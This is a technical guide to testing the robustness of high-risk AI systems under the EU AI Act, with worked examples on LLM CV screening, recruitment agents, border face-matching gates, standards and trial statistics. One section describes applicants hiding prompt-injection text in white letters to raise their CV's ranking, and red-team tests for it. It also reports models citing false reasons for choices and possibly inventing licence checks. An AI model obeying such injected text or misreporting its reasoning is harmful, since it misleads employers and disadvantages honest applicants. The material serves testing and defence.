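- The same CV can get different scores. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and even with the randomness switched off, rounding differences on the servers can change an answer.
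- The provider cannot inspect the model. It sees neither the training data nor the weights, and often not the supplier's logs.
- The supplier can update or withdraw the model, so the reviewer should record the exact version and date of every test.

### Repeated runs

The simplest test is to send the same CVs through the whole assistant many times. Suppose a reviewer runs 200 CVs 20 times each, and 170 of them get the same decision every time. One of the other 30 makes the shortlist in 12 of the 20 runs, or 60%. If p is the chance of being shortlisted, then:

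chance that two runs disagree = 2 × p × (1 − p)

For this applicant, the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, so the decision is close to a coin toss. If that chance averages 40% across the 30 unstable CVs, two runs will disagree on about 6% of all decisions. The reviewer should report this figure along with the 15% of applicants whose result can change between runs.

A provider can reduce the variation by switching off the randomness or averaging several runs, but switching off the randomness can make the assistant simply repeat one arbitrary answer. The reviewer should test whatever setting customers will use.

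### Rewordings that keep the facts

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested whether presentation alone changes a decision. They invented two strong, two borderline and two weak candidates for each of 17 occupations, 102 in total. They produced five versions of every CV: bullet points, wordier text, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with the kind of damage that file extraction can cause. A program checked that the facts had stayed the same and rejected five of the 510 versions.

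Six small open models scored each CV separately. The researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job and counted how often the outcome changed with the presentation. These are some of the results, with a keyword search for comparison:

| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Comparisons that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
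| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The last column somewhat overstates the harm because it includes changes from a tie to a preference, and a fifth of the pairs were candidates of equal strength. Some changes also corrected a wrong decision. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current ones. The keyword search was stable partly because the rewrites kept many of the exact phrases it matches, but it put the stronger candidate ahead in fewer than half of the pairs. A reviewer therefore has to measure both stability and correctness.

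For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, damaged layout changed 47% of comparisons and extra words changed 25%. The researchers treat this breakdown as an illustration, but it is a good reason to test with real files from applicants instead of clean text pasted into the model.

To interpret these numbers, a reviewer also needs to know how often decisions change when the same input is run again. If 6% of decisions change on a rerun and 30% after a rewording, the wording clearly matters. If both figures are 30%, randomness alone may explain the changes.

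Language models can produce the rewordings. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) instructed a model to improve the wording of CV summaries without adding, removing or exaggerating anything, and to keep all job titles, dates and numbers. A person should still check a sample, because rewording "helped to manage" as "managed" changes the evidence. Using more than one model for the rewriting is also safer, in case the model under test favours its own style.

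### Relevant and irrelevant changes to a CV

In most hiring tests, nobody knows for certain which candidate was better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by creating CVs whose qualifications differed in known ways. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they generated a CV that met exactly the stated requirements. They made stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing one, two or three required ones. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then chose between two CVs or abstained.

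When the CVs differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 98% to 99% of pairs. When they differed by one, GPT-5 did so in 83% or 90% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87% or 93%, depending on which model had generated the CVs. Close comparisons are probably common in real hiring, so a provider that reports only easy cases will overstate its system's accuracy. For most models, more than 90% of the errors were abstentions, which take up the employer's time but do less harm than choosing the weaker candidate.

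The researchers also made pairs of CVs with equal qualifications that differed only in wording and in signs of race and gender, such as names or awards. The correct response was to abstain, but most models did so in fewer than 90% of pairs. Some justified their choice by citing "better formatting" when the two CVs had similar formatting. A reviewer should therefore not treat the assistant's written explanation as evidence of what caused a score. When the researchers did not allow abstention, the models generally selected White men least often, although GPT-5 showed hardly any difference between groups. A reviewer who tests only for bias against minorities could miss this pattern.

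A test should include both relevant and irrelevant changes. For a software engineering job, Llama 3.3 70B correctly abstained on 96% of pairs of equally qualified candidates, but it chose the better candidate in only 72% of unequal pairs. A test with only equal pairs would give a perfect score to an assistant that always abstained, even though it would never choose the better candidate.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have replaced several of them. The synthetic CVs probably made the task easier. On anonymised real CVs for software engineers, the share of correct choices was nine percentage points lower on average, although one model improved slightly. An employer that recruits nurses would learn little from results for programmers, and Castleman and colleagues recommend that customers generate such tests from their own job descriptions.

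### Long documents and failing tools

An application for a senior post can be 40 pages long. To test how the system handles long documents, the reviewer can place one decisive fact, such as a required licence, at the beginning, middle or end of applications of 2, 10 and 40 pages, and count how often the score reflects it. Testing 20 applications for each of the nine combinations of length and position takes 180 runs.

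The reviewer should also record the text that reaches the model. If the extraction program cuts off everything after page 10, the model never receives a licence listed on page 30, and the assistant may report to the employer that the applicant has none. The provider can fix this by repairing the program. If the model received the full text but missed the licence, the provider needs a different remedy, such as splitting the application into parts.

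The assistant may also use tools, such as an online register of professional licences. The reviewer injects faults much as for the gate, making the register time out, return nothing, or return another person's record. Language models add a further risk because they can invent plausible information when the real information is missing. The assistant should report that it could not check the licence and leave the case to a person. If it calls the licence valid in 7 of 100 runs while the register is down, an employer could hire an unlicensed nurse.

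### Hostile instructions in documents

A prompt injection is text in a document or other input that causes a language model to follow somebody else's instructions. It can work because the model receives the provider's instructions and an applicant's CV as one stream of text. Some applicants have hidden such text in white letters on a white page.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of prompt injection on two models. Each model ranked ten CVs for an IT support job. One CV contained a short added passage that praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them, but mentioned no new qualification. The researchers repeated this 100 times with the CVs in a different order each time.

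When candidates were equally qualified, the added text raised the CV by about four places on one model. On the other model, it raised the CV by between half a place and two and a half places, depending on the kind of text. When the pool included stronger and weaker candidates, the text could sometimes move a weaker candidate above a stronger one. The advantage shrank as more applicants added such text, and almost disappeared when about 80% did.

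The study used only two short texts, and a determined applicant could try many more, so its figures are not an upper limit. Its results still suggest how to design a test:

1. Add harmless marked instructions to copies of real CVs, in various places and file formats, and compare the results with the clean copies over repeated runs.
2. Use applicants close to the cut-off, where a small gain changes the decision.
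3. Vary the number of CVs with such text, and check what happens to the honest applicants.
4. Give a specialist a fixed time to adapt the texts to the provider's defence.
5. Check whether the assistant warns the employer, and how often it wrongly accuses an honest applicant, such as a security researcher whose CV describes work on prompt injection.

The provider can limit the damage by scoring each CV in a separate request, so that text in one cannot affect another's score. It can also compare the extracted text with what a person would see on the page, which reveals hidden text but not manipulative text that is visible.

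### What suppliers owe under Article 25

These tests show how the assistant behaves, but the model's supplier may already know of weaknesses that would take a reviewer weeks to find. Two paragraphs of Article 25 of the Act deal with this, and the Omnibus strengthened both.

| | Article 25(2) | Article 25(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | An employer sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants | A software company builds its assistant on another company's model |
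| Who must help | The company that first sold the chatbot | The supplier of the model, tool, service or other component |
| What it owes | Documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing | The information, capabilities, access and help that a written agreement specifies |
| Exception | It clearly stated that the system must not be changed into a high-risk one | Free and open-source tools, services, processes and components, but not general-purpose models |

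Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The same applies to companies that put their own name on a high-risk system or substantially modify it. An employer whose personnel department starts using a general chatbot to rank applicants may therefore acquire the duties of Article 15 without realizing it. If the chatbot's terms rule out high-risk use, the employer also has no right to the seller's help under Article 25(2).

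The new text of Article 25(2), printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires disclosure of limitations and failure modes, but Article 25(4) does not. A company that rents a model should therefore write the same duty into its agreement with the supplier. The agreement should also let an outside reviewer use the company's access, because Article 25 gives rights to the provider, not to a reviewer it hires.

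The Omnibus added AI models to the list in Article 25(4) and set fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of both paragraphs. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duties to suppliers of general-purpose models and allow penalties. The fines apply to "providers and operators", so they may not cover a company that supplies only an ordinary web tool.

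The Act does not specify what an agreement must contain. For Article 15, Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests information on:

- average performance, and how it varies with the input, over time and between uses;
- events that could make performance worse;
- how the supplier tested the model, and how thoroughly;
- possible errors and vulnerabilities, and the safeguards against attack;
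- updates and patches.

Schnurr recommends that suppliers send some information unprompted, since a provider cannot ask about an update it does not know about. The provider would request whatever depends on its own use, for example how the model performs on CVs in Polish. A supplier could decline questions that no specific duty requires. It could also show sensitive information to a trusted third party, which would confirm the result to the provider. An outside reviewer would suit this role.

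The paper was written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as part of a series supported by CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper also proposes that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under Article 25(4), and that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk use in their terms. Article 25(4) contains no such exclusion, and large suppliers would benefit from one. But the proposal responds to a real practical problem, because if the software company rents the model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the model's developer and has to get its answers through the cloud company. The Commission plans guidelines on these duties, according to a list on IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments.

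### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

A provider may point out that independent experts have already evaluated the model. Such evaluations are part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that companies can use to show their models comply with the Act. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

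The legal term for these is models with "systemic risk". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the law currently places a model in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while the threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³. A common estimate of the calculations needed is:

6 × number of parameters × number of word fragments in the training text

Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.2 × 10²³ floating-point operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk. If the recruitment assistant uses a small model like this one, the code does not call for external evaluation.

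For models above the threshold, the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for independent external evaluators in addition to the company's own tests. Where appropriate, the evaluators get access to gradients, other internal data, and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder for the company to prepare its next model for the same test.

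A company does not need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences, and the company must not foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm. The second is when the company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

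The code names four risks that companies must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Companies also have to look for other risks, and the code lists discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the possible sources of those risks. But it addresses harm on the scale of the whole EU market, so evaluators can meet all its requirements without testing the model in a high-risk use such as screening CVs.

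### From the model to the hiring system

Even testing the model on CVs would not establish how the assistant performs. Chen and Xiao ran three models with a plain prompt and with the standard chat format their developers had trained them to use. With the chat format, Llama-3.1-8B put the stronger candidate ahead in 78% of pairs, up from 62%. Gemma-2-2B improved from 29% to 58%, but the share of its comparisons that changed with presentation also rose, from 36% to 46%. The models were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt format, which the software company chooses.

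Other parts of the assistant can have a similar effect. Suppose the model judges 97% of clean CVs correctly, but the extraction program scrambles the one CV in ten that has two columns, and the model judges only 60% of those correctly:

overall accuracy = 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%

The supplier's figure of 97% could be correct even though the error rate is 40% for applicants whose CVs have two columns. The cut-off of 70 points, the wording of the instructions and the order of the CVs could each cause further errors.

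An evaluation of the model is still useful for planning the review. If the model did poorly in Polish, the reviewer should start there and assume that the assistant has the same weakness until the provider shows otherwise.

### When the assistant acts on its own

Some recruitment systems are agents. They search for candidates, read their online profiles, write to them and book interviews, and each step depends on the ones before. If every step succeeds with probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, then:

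chance that a task of n steps succeeds = pⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 50-step task 61% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct errors, but one wrong step can also spoil several later ones. The reviewer should therefore measure success on complete tasks and run each task repeatedly. If an agent completes a task in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, an employer that runs the task weekly has only a 43% chance of going eight weeks without a failure.

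The reviewer should check the agent's actions as well as its final result, because the agent might produce the right shortlist after sending a rejection to the wrong person or opening a confidential medical note. The reviewer should list forbidden actions in advance and search the log of every run for them, including runs that produced the correct result. Schnurr points out that providers often cannot see logs on the supplier's side, so the agent should record each request to a tool and each reply.

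Prompt injection is more dangerous with an agent because the injected text can come from any web page or email the agent reads, and can lead to an action as well as a wrong score. The reviewer should plant harmless instructions in each source and see whether the agent acts on them. The most dependable limits are those set outside the model, such as a mail program that sends only to addresses on the applicant list, or a requirement that a person approve every rejection. The reviewer can test such a limit by attempting the forbidden action directly, without first fooling the model.

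Many agents also choose and use outside services while running, such as search engines. A search engine's operator may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system, and Schnurr considers a written agreement hardly feasible in such cases. It is unclear whether Article 25(4) exempts these services, since many are free to use but few are open-source. Their answers also change from day to day, so to compare two versions of an agent fairly, the reviewer can record the answers once and replay them to both. The reviewer can then run a smaller test with the live services.

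If several agents work together, testing each one separately can miss faults that come from their interaction. Suppose one agent summarises the CVs and another scores the summaries. If a summary leaves out a licence, the second agent may score it correctly even though it is incomplete. The reviewer can insert such an error and see whether any later step catches it.

The review should also test what happens when an agent is stopped, because this may leave a task half done. If the employer halts the agent after it has invited 12 of 20 candidates, it should be able to resume without inviting anyone twice or skipping the other eight.

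## Deciding whether a system is robust enough

A review of the border gate might find that it wrongly rejects 3% of travellers in low sun and opens for 12% of impostors in silicone masks. The reviewer must then judge whether these results are good enough. Article 15 of the AI Act gives no figure for an "appropriate" level of robustness, and one figure could not suit every system. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable in a tool that ranks CVs, but at that rate a person detector that makes 1,000 decisions an hour would fail about once an hour.

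Legislators expected harmonised standards to supply the method for this decision. The robustness standard is still at an early stage, so for now reviewers have to set and justify their own thresholds.

### European standards in December 2026

The legal presumption in favour of systems that follow harmonised standards comes from Article 40. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing separate standards for the main subjects:

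| Subject | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project registered in August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project registered in August 2026 |

In an enquiry, national standards bodies vote on a draft, and anyone in their countries can comment. The quality-management draft failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which follows the committee's work. A reviewer can use the published standard to check how a provider organises its work, but not to decide how many travellers the gate may reject.

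CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. ETUC says it includes methods for determining whether a provider's measures bring risk to an acceptable level.

The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, goes into more detail about testing. Its contents list, reproduced by iTeh Standards, has chapters on adversarial testing, the attacker's assumed knowledge and acceptance criteria. The draft covers each kind of attack in Article 15(5), but its introduction rules out any guarantee against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. A reviewer would do well to read those justifications first, because they show where the provider departed from the usual methods. The draft does not cover conventional IT security, so a provider could follow it in full and still have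 a factory-set password on the gate's door controller. CEN plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional steps that the two bodies took in October 2025 to speed up the work. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard to skip its final vote after a successful enquiry. If a standard skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with the comments from the enquiry only in the next edition. The first editions may therefore contain flaws that experts have already pointed out, so a reviewer should still test a system whose provider followed the standard.

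### How accuracy and robustness became separate projects

One draft, prEN 18229-2, originally covered both accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 expected to send it for enquiry on 11 February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By July, however, that number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to a list in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both the new robustness project and the one on accuracy.

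Neither entry gives a reason for the split or a due date. The most likely reason is that the Commission's request to the standards bodies lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, as StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows. JTC 21 also divided a companion draft on logging, transparency and human oversight into three parts, one for each item. The Commission checks every draft before it goes to enquiry, and a draft is easier to check if it covers a single item. This is only an inference, and an objection from the Commission or a disagreement within the committee could also have caused the split.

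The two standards bodies had aimed to finish the whole set by the end of 2026, but the robustness part will not be ready by then. The quality-management standard took nearly a year from the start of enquiry to publication, and the schedule for the cybersecurity standard allows eight months. Even on an eight-month schedule, JTC 21 would have to send the robustness draft for enquiry by early April 2027 to publish it before 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply. The Commission would then have to cite it in the Official Journal. Until it does, providers of biometric systems have no standard that would let them avoid a notified body.

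The renumbering can mislead buyers. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below the title describes a document on transparency. A buyer who asks for compliance with "EN 18229-2" in a tender could therefore set no robustness requirements.

The finished standard may not contain thresholds either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as "not specific to any particular sector". If the robustness part has the same scope, reviewers will probably be able to use it to choose metrics and tests but will have to decide for themselves how many rejected travellers are acceptable.

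In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) has published a non-binding guide for providers. In one example, a tester checks a system that detects false reports by selecting equal numbers of true and false reports, changing 5% of the words in each at random, and measuring how much the system's answers vary. Providers can use the guide to organise their tests, but following it creates no legal presumption.

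### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is an overview, which CEN and CENELEC adopted as a technical report in December 2023, according to Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023). Part 2 covers mathematical proofs of robustness and Part 3 covers statistical tests. None of them is a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

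Part 3 is the most useful for setting thresholds. The December 2025 draft by ISO/IEC (2025), which national bodies could vote on until 27 April 2026, requires testers to set each threshold before the assessment. They must base it on the task, the use and its context, and on existing knowledge and good practice. The draft offers several measures to compare with a threshold:

- the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions;
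- the share of individual tests that the system fails, for example when a typing error changes its answer;
- the estimated probability that the system violates a robustness requirement.

The draft also describes measures based on the geometry of the model's data and outputs, but recommends them only for comparing models. A provider that offers such a score as proof of robustness is going against the draft's advice.

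Testers must also document whether each condition lies inside or outside the system's intended domain. In the draft's example, background noise is inside the domain of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, while Austrian German is outside it. A buyer in Austria needs to know if the recogniser does poorly on Austrian speakers, even though such a result does not mean it fails at its purpose.

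Under the draft's rule, a system passes as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, however few trials it has had. The gate would pass after ten crossings without an error, because its measured failure rate would be zero. A reviewer therefore has to add a rule on how many trials are enough.

### Benchmarks and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to encourage benchmarks, but it sets no deadline. A benchmark would let a buyer compare two face matchers on the same images, as NIST's tests already do, but someone would still have to decide what score is sufficient. A good score also does not create a presumption that the system complies with the Act.

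For cybersecurity, Article 42(3) lets a provider rely on the Cyber Resilience Act instead of a harmonised standard, but only if the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence of protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples, and a reviewer should ask for the tests that support the declaration.

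### Transparency in standard-setting

A standard can determine in practice how strict the Act is, so it matters who writes it. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration. It objected that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish who sits on JTC 21 and which interests they represent. According to the Ombudsman, it also said that large technology companies dominated the work and that minutes were not public.

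In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also suggested ways the Commission could encourage these bodies to be more open.

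The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not show whether the standards are strict enough. If a future standard allows a weak test, a reviewer may not be able to find out who argued for it and why, but can still run a stricter test and report both results.

### Setting a threshold without a standard

One way to set a robustness threshold is to start from the harm a failure would cause. The reviewer then compares that threshold with the performance of the process the system replaces and with the state of the art. A gate that checks travellers' identities, for example, needs separate thresholds for accepting impostors and rejecting honest travellers, because the two errors cause different harm.

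Suppose the border police estimate that 100 people a year will try to get through the gates with a lookalike's passport. The police decide that at most two may succeed, so the gates may accept at most 2% of impostors. The estimate is uncertain because nobody counts the impostors who succeed, so the reviewer should check how the threshold changes if the true number of attempts is higher. With 300 attempts, the gates could accept only about 0.7% of impostors.

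The limit on how many honest travellers the gates may wrongly reject depends on how quickly staff can check them. If six gates handle 24 people a minute in total and one officer can check two a minute, a queue forms once the gates reject more than about 8% of travellers. To leave a margin for busy periods, the police might set the limit at 5%.

The reviewer then measures how officers perform with the same volunteers in the same light, and looks for test results from competing gates:

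| Basis | Impostors accepted | Honest travellers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Limit derived from harm | 2% | 5% |
| Officers at the desk | 5% | 1% |
| Best competing gate | 1% | 2% |
| Threshold for this gate | 1% | 2% |

The limit derived from harm is the most the police can tolerate. The reviewer adopts the stricter figures because the competing gate shows that a provider can do better, and Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to difficult conditions. The gate under review must meet both figures at the same setting.

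Officers wrongly reject 1% of honest travellers, fewer than any gate does. A higher rate is acceptable for the gate because it sends the people it rejects to an officer, so they lose only a few minutes. If rejected travellers missed their flights, 1% would be the better threshold. Officers also accept 5% of impostors, which would be too lenient a standard for the gate. Mistakes vary from one officer to another, but the same software makes the same mistake at every airport that uses it, and an impostor who discovers it can return.

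When no available system meets the limit, the provider or the police can restrict the system's use, for example by closing the gates whenever a light meter shows that the sun is too low. Relaxing the limit instead would expose the public to a risk that the police had already judged too high.

The police or a ministry should decide how many impostors a country will accept. The reviewer should check the reasoning and record the thresholds with a date before testing begins. The thresholds should apply to the worst-performing group as well as to the average.

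### How many trials a claim needs

Even a bad system can get through a short test. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, then:

chance of n trials without an error = (1 − p)ⁿ

A provider might claim that its gate wrongly rejects fewer than 1 in 1,000 honest travellers. The reviewer wants a test that a gate with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass at most 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. The required number of trials without an error is:

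n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, so 2,995 trials

Dividing three by the error rate gives roughly the number of error-free trials needed. For the 1% and 2% thresholds in the table above, 299 and 149 are enough.

The test is hard even for good systems. A gate with a true error rate of 1 in 5,000, five times better than the claim, would still make at least one error in 2,995 trials 45% of the time. A longer test can allow some errors:

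| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a gate with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 87% |
| 3 | About 7,750 | 93% |

The reviewer has to choose a row before the test. If the reviewer plans 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,740 when one error occurs, a gate with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has two chances to pass, and will do so 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians have methods for tests that may stop early or continue, but the reviewer must build them into the plan.

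A system can miss its test target and still be good enough. With one to six errors in 2,995 trials, the true error rate could plausibly lie on either side of 1 in 1,000. The reviewer needs at least seven errors to say with 95% confidence that the gate is worse than claimed. The report should distinguish "does not meet the threshold" from "not shown to meet the threshold".

### Several conditions at once

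The claim might cover six conditions: even light, low sun, a dirty lens, old passport photographs, glasses and wheelchair users. If the reviewer divided 2,995 trials equally among them, each would get about 499. If a condition's 499 trials produced no errors, the reviewer could conclude only that its error rate is below about 0.6%, or 1 in 167.

To support the claim in each condition separately, the reviewer needs 2,995 error-free trials in each, or 17,970 in total. At 15 seconds a crossing, the trials take 75 hours at one gate. The low-sun trials alone take 12.5 hours, and the sun may be low enough for only an hour on a clear day.

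This number is sufficient if the gate has to pass in all six conditions to get any approval. A gate that is too unreliable in even one of them then has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a reviewer may prefer to approve the gate for whichever conditions it passes. In that case there are six opportunities to be wrong. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000 in all six, the chance of at least one undeserved pass would be:

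1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%

If the 95% confidence must hold for all six results together, the simplest solution is to divide the 5% by six, which leaves 0.83% for each condition. This takes 4,786 error-free trials per condition, or 28,716 in total.

Few buyers will pay for that many trials. For a rare condition, the reviewer can accept a weaker claim, such as an error rate below 1% in low sun, which takes 299 error-free trials. The reviewer can also test the face matcher on stored photographs, which is much cheaper, and use fewer live crossings to check the camera and the door. The report should then state that the large number of trials applies only to the matcher.

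### When trials are not independent

The calculations assume that each trial provides new information. In practice, one volunteer often crosses many times. If the gate recognises somebody easily, it will probably do so again a minute later. A rough correction is:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of crossings per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. If 300 volunteers cross ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 crossings provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. If there are no errors, the test shows an error rate below about 1 in 180, rather than the 1 in 1,000 it would show if all the crossings were independent. If ρ is 1, repeat crossings add no information, so the effective sample is 300 and the limit is about 1 in 100.

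A reviewer cannot estimate ρ from a test without errors, because every result is the same. The reviewer can estimate it from earlier tests that produced errors, or take the cautious approach of counting people instead of crossings. Under that approach, supporting the claim of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 different volunteers.

Test results can also depend on one another because they share conditions or inputs. If all the trials in low sun take place on one afternoon, a thin layer of cloud could make the whole set too easy. Photographs of 1,000 people can form 499,500 pairs for testing false matches, but each face appears in 999 of them, so one unusual face can affect many results. Running a language model 20 times on each of 200 CVs gives 4,000 results about only 200 CVs. AESIA's method has the same limit, since altering one report many times tests the system thoroughly on versions of that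 report but reveals little about how it handles others. AESIA acknowledges that such results do not extend beyond the samples tested.

### Attackers do not choose at random

Suppose one face image in 100,000 contains a pattern that makes the gate open for anyone. The chance that this pattern appears at least once in 2,995 random trials is about 3%. The gate would probably pass the test, and the claim of 1 in 1,000 would be true for ordinary travellers, but not for an attacker who knows the pattern.

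The reviewer needs adversarial tests no matter how many random trials are run, because an attack might depend on a pattern that no ordinary traveller would show.

Sampling is still useful once the reviewer has chosen an attack. If 30 different people try 30 different silicone masks, the results help the reviewer estimate how often masks of that type work, though they do not show whether a better type exists.

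A threshold for attacks should therefore specify the type of attacker and the effort allowed, as well as a success rate. For example, the police could require that specialists with the model's weights and three weeks to prepare find no mask that works against the gate in more than 5% of attempts. If they find one that works in 20%, the gate fails the requirement, no matter how many ordinary travellers it handled correctly.

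### What the report should contain

A reader who was not present at the tests should be able to tell from the report what the reviewer tested and how far to trust the result. For the gate, it should cover:

- **System.** The software version and its digital fingerprint, the camera model, the matching threshold and other settings, and the dates of the tests. If the system uses a rented model, the report also needs that model's exact version.
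- **Conditions.** Those that the reviewer tested, those they left out, and why. "No children took part, because we could not obtain consent in time" is more useful than silence about children.
- **Access.** What the reviewer could see and use, what the provider refused, and who chose and paid the reviewer.
- **Methods.** The dated test plan, the thresholds and the reasons for them, the source of the test data, and any later changes to the plan. The report should list every discarded trial. In a test that allows no errors, discarding one failed crossing because the volunteer blinked turns a fail into a pass.
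- **Failures.** All of them, by condition and group, including those that the provider repaired during the review.
- **Attacks.** Each attack that the reviewer tried, the time and skills it took, and whether it worked.
- **Uncertainty.** The number of trials and of different people, the highest error rate consistent with the results, and the assumptions about dependence.
- **Verdict.** A separate result for each threshold, with its limits.

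A short verdict might read as follows:

> Version 4.2 of the gate meets both thresholds in even indoor light and with a dirty lens. In low sun it rejects too many travellers who wear glasses. We could not establish whether it meets the thresholds for passport photographs more than eight years old. In three weeks, specialists with access to the weights found no mask that worked in more than 5% of attempts. This verdict does not cover outdoor gates, children or other software versions.

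Such a verdict is less convenient than a seal of approval, but the airport can act on it. It can install blinds, send holders of old passports to an officer and keep the gates indoors. A single grade would hide these differences and let a provider offset a failure in low sun with a good result in even light.

Before the tests, the reviewer and the buyer should agree on what to publish. The public version should include the system version, the test conditions, the results, the verdict with its limits, and who paid for the review. It can leave out personal data, trade secrets and instructions for a working attack, as long as it discloses that the reviewer found one and how often it worked. The provider may need some weeks to fix the weakness before publication, but the police should hear about it at once because they can close the gates.

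The contract should also prohibit the provider from advertising the verdict without stating its limits. Otherwise the provider could truthfully say that independent experts had tested the gate and found that it met both thresholds, without mentioning the caveat about sunlight.

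## What happens after approval when the system or its setting changes

A verdict on version 4.2 of the border gate covers the software, cameras and lighting that the reviewer tested. Three years later, the airport may have demolished the building that shaded its window, the police may have retrained the face matcher on photos of past travellers, and the manufacturer may have released version 4.3. Any of these changes could make the verdict wrong.

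The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but the definition in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text covers only changes to the AI system itself, such as a new software version, and not changes to its setting. The loss of a building therefore cannot trigger a new assessment, even if it doubles the gate's error rate, so someone has to monitor the gate to notice the increase.

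### Drift at the border gate

Drift is a distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. Suppose the gate wrongly rejects 12% of honest travellers when the image is dark and 1% otherwise. Once the building is gone, low sun reaches the gate more often:

| Image | Share at the review | Share a year later | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Normal | 75% | 70% | 1% |
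| Very bright | 20% | 15% | 1% |

The overall error rate rises from 1.55% to 2.65%, although the software is the same. If the police had set a 2% limit on the overall rate, the gate would have met it at the review and would now exceed it.

The population stability index measures how far the inputs have moved:

index = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

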